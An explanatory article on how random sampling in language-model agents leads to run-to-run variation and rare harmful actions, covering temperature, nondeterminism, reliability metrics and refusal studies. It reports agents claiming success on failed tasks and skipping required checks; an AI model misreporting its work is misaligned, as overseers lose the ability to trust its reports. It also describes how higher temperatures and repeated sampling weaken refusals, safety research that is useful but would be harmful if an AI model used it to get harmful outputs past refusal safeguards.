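# Random sampling in AI agents: rare harmful actions and resampling safeguards

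## How a language-model agent makes random choices

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task by repeatedly asking a large language model what to do next. The model answers in text, and the program turns some of that text into actions, such as running a search, editing a file, making a payment or messaging a customer. In ordinary use, a random draw determines each piece of the text. Two runs (complete attempts) of the same agent on the same task can therefore differ in their wording, plan and actions. An agent that behaves well in a thousand runs may do damage in the next one. Developers can also use the randomness as a safeguard by drawing several answers to the same question, then comparing them, taking a vote, or holding back an action when the answers disagree.

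### From scores to a sampled token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, it computes one score for every token in that vocabulary. These scores, known as logits, can be any positive or negative number, so a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the probability of token $i$ is

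$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer or the model's provider chooses.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a customer-support agent handling a refund request. To simplify the arithmetic, they give the model only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case to a person (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). A real tokenizer splits action names into several tokens, so the choice between two actions is made at the first token where their names differ. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these logits are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 19.13. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying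 the request.

Temperature divides the gaps between logits, so the ratio of two probabilities is $p_i/p_j = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. The logit for looking up the order is 3.5 higher than the logit for denying the request. At $T=1$, the lookup is therefore about 33 times as likely as the denial, which comes up roughly once in 52 draws. At $T=0.5$, the lookup is about 1,100 times as likely, and the denial comes up once in 1,260 draws. At $T=2$, the lookup is only about 6 times as likely, and the denial comes up once in 13 draws. The denial has a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero.

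The software lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. A draw below 0.637 selects the lookup, a draw of 0.70 selects escalation, and a draw of 0.99 falls in the narrow last interval, which selects denying the request. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, here the lookup. The formula is undefined at $T=0$ because it would divide by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of zero generally uses greedy decoding for that setting.

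The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose whole output follows from a starting value called the seed. The same seed, model, text and arithmetic produce the same tokens. Cohere, a company that sells access to its language models, lets developers supply a seed, though its *predictable outputs* page warns that updates to the model may invalidate it. Fixing a seed makes a draw repeatable but not safer, because if the seed produces 0.99, the agent denies the refund every time.

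Two further rules cut off the unlikely end of the list before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches $p$. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, credit top-k to Fan and colleagues, as a guard against bizarre low-probability words, and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues, who had found that greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text. Applied to the refund example, the settings give these probabilities:

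| Setting | Look up order | Escalate | Ask question | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $T=0.5$ | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| $T=1$ | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| $T=2$ | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| $T=1$, top-k with $k=2$ | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| $T=1$, top-p with $p=0.9$ | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

Both truncation rules remove the denial here, but they are weak safeguards. They filter one token at a time, based only on its probability, and a rare piece of text need not contain any rare tokens. For example, a harmful sentence that depends on ten successive choices, each with probability one half, appears about once in 1,024 attempts, and neither rule at the settings above would remove any of those ten tokens.

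### The agent loop

After each draw, the software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. The number of possible continuations grows very fast with length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of twenty tokens. The neural network itself need not be random, because the draw happens after it calculates the probabilities.

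An agent wraps a second loop around this one. The program first assembles a context, meaning all the text the model will receive: the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, a list of available tools. The model generates a response. The program parses the response into an action, such as a database query, and some outside system carries the action out and returns a result. The program adds that result to the context and calls the model again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write a whole run as a single sequence,

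$$\tau = (C_1,\ G_1, R_1,\ \dots,\ G_K, R_K)$$

in which $C_1$ is the opening context, $G_k$ the model's response at step $k$, $R_k$ the result that comes back, and $K$ the number of steps, with all the pieces joined end to end. Every token depends on everything to its left. One different token near the start changes the probabilities of all the later ones, and it may also change which results come back from the tools. In the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, repeated runs often parted within the first few percent of their tokens.

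Suppose the customer's parcel arrived broken, and two runs start from the same text and the same four probabilities. In the first run, the draw is 0.31 and the agent looks up the order. The record includes the courier's damage report, which enters the context, and a refund becomes the likely next action. In the second run, the draw is 0.99 and the agent sends a refusal. The customer writes back to complain. The context now holds a refusal and a complaint but no damage report, and a likely continuation is a paragraph defending the refusal with a clause from the returns policy.

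The difference in wording can be much smaller than that between "look up" and "deny". Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that in one run queries for accounts with the status "active", and in another for accounts with the status "active" or "pending". If the agent then deletes the accounts on the resulting list, the second run also deletes the pending customers' data.

### The harm probability of an input

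Because outputs vary, the question of whether an agent is safe on a given task has a probability for an answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it for a single input $c$. Let $x$ be an output that the model samples in response to $c$, and let $h(x;c)$ be a judge that returns 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

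$$Q(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\,[\,h(x;c)\,]$$

is the average of the judge's verdicts over all the outputs the model might give, each weighted by its probability. Angell and colleagues call this the query-risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the name elicitation probability for the chance that a query produces some target behaviour. "Harm probability" will serve for both.

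For an agent the output is the whole run, so the average goes over complete sequences of actions. Take the refund case again, at a temperature of 1, and count a run as harmful if it ends in a wrongful denial. The first token leads straight there with probability 0.019. Suppose further that a wrongful denial follows in one run in 1,000 after the agent has looked up the order, in one in 100 after a clarifying question, and never after escalation. The harm probability is then

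$$0.019 + 0.637 \times 0.001 + 0.142 \times 0.01 \approx 0.021$$

or about one run in 48. Most of it comes from a single token, though in a longer task the contributions could be spread thinly over thousands of different paths.

The measured harm probability depends on the judge as well as the model. Angell and colleagues use an automatic judge that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A stricter or looser cut-off would give the same model a different harm probability on the same input. Harm probability also depends on the decoding settings. If an agent decoded greedily, on perfectly repeatable hardware and in an unchanging environment, each input would lead to exactly one run, so its harm probability would be either 0 or 1.

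### Sampling, inputs and environment

The harm probability is calculated for a fixed input, so it reflects only the variation from the model's own sampling. Inputs also vary, because customers bring different complaints and phrase the same complaint in different ways, and each wording yields its own set of probabilities. Angell and colleagues observe that safety evaluations have mostly explored variation in inputs, by trying many prompts and drawing one or a few outputs for each.

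The overall rate of harmful results doesn't show how the risk is distributed across requests. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 requests once each, and 100 of the results are harmful. Every request might have a 1% chance of harm, or 100 requests might produce harm every time and the other 9,900 never. These cases can't be distinguished with only one run per request, but they need different remedies. In the first case, a second draw on a failed request will almost certainly be harmless, so comparing samples can expose the harmful one. In the second case, every new draw on a failed request will also be harmful, so the samples will agree and comparing them won't expose the harm.

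The environment is the third source. An order's status changes between Monday and Tuesday, a web page gets edited, a service times out and the agent tries another route. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed has no hold over any of this. Nor can it help when the program's memory or document search supplies different material, since the model then receives a different context even though the user typed the same words. Writing $e$ for the state of the environment, an agent's overall rate of harm is a nested average,

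$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\cdot \mid c,\,e)}\,[\,h(\tau)\,]$$

over inputs, then environments, then sampled runs. An experimenter who wants to see the innermost average alone has to freeze the other two, for instance by giving the agent the same request each time and restoring the same copy of the database before every run. Recorded tool results can stand in for live ones, as long as the agent takes the actions for which somebody recorded a result.

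### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

On a commercial service, greedy decoding usually does not remove the first source entirely, although in principle it should. Computers store each number to a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of addition can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives a sum of 1238, which rounds to 1240.

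A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token, and their order depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from September 2025, explains why. To use its hardware efficiently, a server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can handle its own share of the requests and compute each sum in a single pass. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine the partial results. This changes the order of additions for the same request, so its logits come out slightly different. Users cannot see or control who else is using the server.

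The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but the batch varies. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, and the results matched to the last bit. This contradicts a popular explanation, that results vary because the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, also name varying batch size as the largest source of the variation in their own system.

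Such tiny shifts matter only where two tokens are almost tied for first place. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small open model's top choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32, using a 16-bit number format. The top choice changed only where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. The logits for the lookup and the escalation in the refund example are 1.15 apart, so batching would not change that decision. However, a long run contains thousands of token choices, and a change in one of them can change the rest of the run.

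Number format and hardware also affect the results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the shifts were eight times as large in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format common in AI work, as in the standard 16-bit format, and that no choices changed in the 32-bit format. The same operation on Apple's chips gave bit-identical results whatever the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the number and type of GPUs also changed what models wrote under greedy decoding.

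Engineers can force a fixed order of additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, its outputs became identical, but the server's time on a test load rose from 26 seconds to 42. Fixing the order also does not remove variation caused by a changing environment. Anthropic warns developers in the documentation for its programming library that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

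Developers can no longer request temperature zero on some leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, current in December 2026, tells them to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. Google still accepted a temperature for Gemini 3, but its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, from November 2025, strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or weaker reasoning.

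## How much identical runs of an agent differ

Researchers measure how much an agent's results depend on chance by giving it the same task several times under the same settings and counting the successes. Besides the plain success rate, they often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. When $k=1$, both equal the plain success rate, usually written pass@1. Pass@k suits work where somebody can check several results and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests, while pass^k is better for an agent that acts for real on every run, such as one that issues refunds.

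### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent makes $m$ runs at a task and $c$ of them succeed. The standard estimators consider every possible group of $k$ runs out of the $m$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If the agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and $k$ is 3, then four of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. Pass@3 is therefore $1 - 4/120 \approx 0.967$, and pass^3 is $20/120 \approx 0.167$.

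*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that cubing the observed success rate, which here gives $0.6^3 = 0.216$, overestimates pass^3 on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two runs, it succeeds twice with probability 1/4 and once with probability 1/2. Squaring the observed rate gives 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.375. The estimator above gives 1 and 0, for an average of 0.25.

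For a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks, researchers compute these figures for each task and average them. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. The first agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are also 50%, but the second agent's are 97% and 3%.

### Sixty thousand attempts at software repair

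Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults that uses automated tests to check repairs. They ran twelve configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds (the programs that run the agent loop) and two temperature settings. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

A score from a single round of 500 tasks was imprecise. The gap between the best and worst of the ten rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. A developer who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported an improvement of more than three points.

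In all six pairs of configurations, scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the temperature the model's developers recommended. Qwen3-32B's scores, for example, ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score with the first scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, while a larger model, Devstral 2, scored about the same at both temperatures.

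Results vary much more on individual tasks than in the overall benchmark score. With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, never solved 47.1%, and had mixed results on the other 37.4%. The score changed little from round to round because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%, so the tasks clearly also differed in difficulty. Devstral 2 was steadier with the first scaffold, with a pass@1 of 63.5% and mixed results on 27.1% of tasks.

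With the first scaffold, two runs of DeepSWE-preview on the same task first differed at a median position of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one case in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Two runs shared their first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file. It found the right file but inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second run searched a whole directory, examined more of the code and produced a working repair.

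Repeating the benchmark makes comparisons more trustworthy. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between rounds, detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ between two agents takes about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

rounds for each agent, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median standard deviation in these experiments was 1.5 points, so a two-point difference needs 9 rounds per agent and a one-point difference needs 36.

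However, running each task more times cannot make up for having too few tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the average success rate was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which greatly overstates how much the experiment shows about other tasks.

### Newer models

The models in that experiment were well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined several newer ones on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose 66 tasks an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. They used five runs per task from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Their counts imply the following results:

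| Model | Solved in first run | Solved in every run | Solved at least once | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 34 | 52 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 22 | 50 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 22 | 46 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 8 | 36 | 28 |

Claude Fable 5.1 solved four fewer tasks than Claude Opus 5.5 in the first run, but twelve fewer if we count only tasks that a model solved in every run. The leaderboard entries used different scaffolds and settings, so some of the differences may not come from the models. A few tasks had fewer than five valid runs.

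A second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, uses scripts to grade long professional tasks as passed, partly passed or failed. Sediqin and colleagues ran each model five times on 50 of these tasks, using the same scaffold for every model. The share of tasks whose grade changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 38% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 22% for its predecessor, Opus 5, the reverse of their order on Terminal-Bench. With only 50 tasks, the margins of error for these two models overlap.

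Five runs per task also give only a rough estimate of how unstable the grades are. Sediqin and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 twice in the same configuration. Grades changed on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one test and on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87 in the other. That 46% is 23 tasks, while a random draw would be expected to give about 13.

### Separating the causes

Random sampling is only one reason an agent succeeds at a task once and then fails at it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, separated several causes using OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

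In one experiment, three small open models ran with greedy decoding and software that gives identical outputs however requests are batched, to remove the randomness of sampling. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. For all three models, it was still noticeably lower than the share of tasks solved in a single run. The remaining variation probably came from small differences on the desktop. In a separate test with stronger models, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%, while two other models showed no significant change.

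Vague instructions mattered more for some models. An instruction may have several reasonable readings, and an agent may choose a different one in each run, though the grading script accepts only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the script would check. Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. Part of this gain reflects better performance rather than greater consistency, because single-run success rates rose too. Kimi's pass^3 fell slightly as a share of its single-run success rate.

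Agents may also choose a different plan each time. When the experimenters wrote a plan based on an agent's earlier runs and gave it to the agent for later ones, GPT-5's pass^3 rose further, to 65.1% after two rounds of refinement. Sonnet 4.6 did not benefit. The method required knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, information that is often unavailable to a deployed agent.

Training can also reduce the variation. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. But across all the business areas, pass@5, the chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, did not change significantly. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

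### Measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures, grouped into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. They applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

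Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. A task contributes 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Consistent failure therefore counts the same as consistent success. Two further measures compare what agents did along the way. One compares how often each type of action occurred in two runs, and the other counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but varied much more in the order.

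Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ in more ways.

For safety, they asked a language model to check each record of an agent's work against rules, for example that the agent must verify a customer's identity and refund the correct amount. Their safety score is

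$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They keep it out of the overall reliability score, because an average could conceal an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent that commits the gravest violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

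### Failed tasks and harmful actions

Apart from the safety score, the figures above measure whether runs succeed or fail. A failed run may do no damage, for instance if the agent gives up and asks for help, and a successful run can be unsafe. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. A test that checks only the final booking would pass this run.

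An agent's success rate puts an upper limit on its probability of harm only if the grader counts every harmful run as a failure. In that case, an agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs at a task could do harm in anywhere from zero to 20% of them.

In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models broke the rules on the service desk much less often than older ones, but their consistency barely improved.

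Sediqin and colleagues also counted runs in which an agent failed but claimed success, which can do harm if somebody relies on the claim. On Terminal-Bench, the models with less stable results also misreported more of their failures. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 27% of tasks and reported 25% of its failures as successes. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on 42% of tasks and misreported 63% of its failures, and the other three models fell between these two or level with GPT-5.6 Sol. This pattern did not hold on Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the most stable of eight models but made 40 false claims, while the less stable Opus 5.5 made 6. Both counts of false claims come from one run per task, so they measure how common such claims are but not how much they vary between runs.

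Some wrong actions are too common to be unlucky draws. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models industrial data to analyse, with checks along the way. For example, an agent that found a measuring instrument too inaccurate for the next analysis to mean anything should stop or change course. The models correctly continued 92% of the time when the data passed a check, but acted correctly only 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 cases, an agent reported the correct result of the check and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out. An agent that made this mistake in every run would earn a perfect score for outcome consistency. Telling the agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task helped some models, and raised Claude Fable 5.1's rate of correct decisions after a failed check from 17% to 44%.

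Variation in success is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent does harm. To measure harm, a judge must examine every run for harmful actions, including the successful runs. The pass@k formula works unchanged, with $c$ as the number of harmful runs. If one of ten runs is harmful, the estimated chance of at least one harmful run in five is $1 - \binom{9}{5}/\binom{10}{5} = 0.5$. If none of the ten is harmful, the estimate is zero for every $k$ up to ten, even though the true probability may well be higher.

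## Temperature and rare harmful outputs

A lower temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, which helps prevent rare harm when the most likely option is safe but makes harm more frequent when that option is harmful.

### The odds rule

Suppose that the next token must be one of two, a harmful one with logit $z_h$ or a safe one with logit $z_s$. The odds of harm are the probability of the harmful token divided by the probability of the safe one. By the softmax formula, these odds are $e^{(z_h - z_s)/T}$, which equals $e^{z_h - z_s}$ raised to the power $1/T$. The odds at a temperature of 1 are $e^{z_h - z_s}$. Writing $p$ for the harm probability at a temperature of 1 and $p_T$ for the harm probability at temperature $T$ gives

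$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

If $p$ is 0.0001, the odds at a temperature of 1 are 1 to 9,999, or about 0.0001. At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2, and squaring the odds gives about 0.00000001. At $T=2$ the exponent is one half, and the square root of the odds is about 0.01. Odds this small are almost the same as probabilities. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 therefore makes the harmful token about 100 times as common, and halving it to 0.5 makes the token 10,000 times as rare. The last column of this table applies the rule to a harmful token that starts with a probability of 0.6:

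| Temperature | Rare harmful token | Frequency of the rare token | Likely harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | never | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000001 | once in 100 million draws | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | once in 10,000 draws | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.002 | once in 465 draws | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.01 | once in 101 draws | 0.551 |

An agent that faced the second choice 1,000 times would do harm about 600 times at a temperature of 1, and all 1,000 times under greedy decoding. Lower temperatures push the probabilities of two options towards 0 and 1, and higher ones pull them towards one half. When harm is the more likely option, raising the temperature therefore reduces its probability, but can't bring it below one half.

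With more than two possible tokens, the rule still holds for the odds between any two of them, but not for the odds between groups. Suppose one harmful token has a probability of 0.4 and three safe tokens have 0.2 each. The agent picks a safe token in 60% of draws at temperature 1, but greedy decoding always picks the harmful one. If instead six harmful tokens have probabilities of 0.1 each and one safe token has 0.4, the chance of picking a harmful token falls from 60% at temperature 1 to 27% at 0.5, and to zero with greedy decoding.

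### From single tokens to whole runs

A harmful run usually involves many token choices. Even when each choice follows the odds rule, the probability of the whole run doesn't. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the belief that it does as a common misconception.

For example, suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. With probability 0.4, the agent asks which files to delete, which is safe. With probability 0.6, it chooses for itself. It then deletes either a folder still in use, with probability 0.6, or a temporary folder, with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the harm probability is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. At $T=0.5$, each of the two steps towards harm has a probability of 0.692, so the harm probability rises to 0.479. Applying the odds rule to the whole run would wrongly give 0.24. Under greedy decoding, the agent deletes the folder in use every time.

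The rule fails because the software rescales the probabilities at every step, and the effect of this depends on the path. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. If a run $x$ has probability $p(x)$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the sum, over all possible tokens at step $t$, of their probabilities raised to the power $1/T$. The odds rule would hold between whole runs only if the product of these sums were the same for every run. In the disk example at $T=0.5$, $Z_t$ is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ at each choice, and 1 wherever only one continuation is possible. The harmful run passes through two choices, so its probability is $0.36^2/(0.52 \times 0.52) = 0.479$. The run in which the agent asks the user passes through one, so its probability is $0.4^2/0.52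 = 0.308$. At a temperature of 1, asking the user was the likeliest single run, with 0.4 against 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the likeliest token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the likeliest run.

Top-p sampling doesn't solve this problem, even though it removes rare tokens. In the disk example with $p=0.9$, it removes nothing, because each step offers two ordinary options and both are needed to reach 0.9. With $p=0.5$, it keeps only the likelier option at each step, so in every run the agent deletes the folder that is in use.

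### Refusals at different temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how temperature affects whether chat models refuse harmful requests. The 876 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections, and had no added text designed to trick the models. Four models answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature, giving 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Top-p and top-k sampling were off. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

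Across the 20 answers, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The next table counts only changes between the five seeds at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
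| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, but full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may have been too incoherent to help with the request, though the study did not measure coherence. The odds rule may also explain this result. A higher temperature can make models comply more often with requests they almost always refuse and less often with requests they almost always answer. Both changes produce more mixed labels, but average compliance can rise or fall. The number of label changes therefore doesn't show whether a model has become more or less harmful.

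Some of the label changes also came from the judging. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled about 35,000 answers from two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Because most answers were refusals, the judges would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.62. Agreement was much lower on the most serious label, full compliance. Claude gave that label to 2,915 answers, but the second judge gave it to only 1,417 of them and called 940 refusals. When Larsen kept only the answers the judges agreed on, the share of requests with more than one label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

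The Claude judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text for all five seeds on 154 requests, yet the judge's labels varied on 9 of them. Some of the variation also came from the partial label. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal.

The instability occurred mostly on requests whose harmfulness is debatable. On 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 answers received the same label. Its answers did not vary that much on any of the 15 requests about self-harm. The four models are small by 2026 standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger models may behave differently.

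### Higher temperatures with the same number of draws

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, went above a temperature of 1 with seven open models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They collected each model's greedy answers to 2,650 prompts and selected the prompts that it refused. They then drew ten answers to each of these at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. The figures below are the shares of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal:

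| Model | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The number of draws was always ten, so the increases come from temperature. Six of the seven models used top-p and top-k at every temperature, and their refusals still weakened.

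Because the experiment used only prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, it couldn't show how often sampling replaces a harmful greedy answer with a refusal. A non-refusal also isn't always harmful, and some of the refused prompts were innocent questions that only sounded dangerous. Howard and colleagues measured harm more directly, using prompts to which the models had given harmless greedy answers. At a temperature of 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the sampled answers were harmful.

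### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues looked for much rarer failures. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, again without any attempt to trick the models. For each request, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
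|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This comparison changes both the temperature and the number of draws, from one to 10,000, so it doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. If each answer to a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 10,000 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A single draw at a temperature of 1 would almost certainly be safe, just as the greedy answer was. A fair test of temperature would use the same number of draws at each setting. The results do show that a safe greedy answer is weak evidence about what the same model will produce when the same request is sampled thousands of times.

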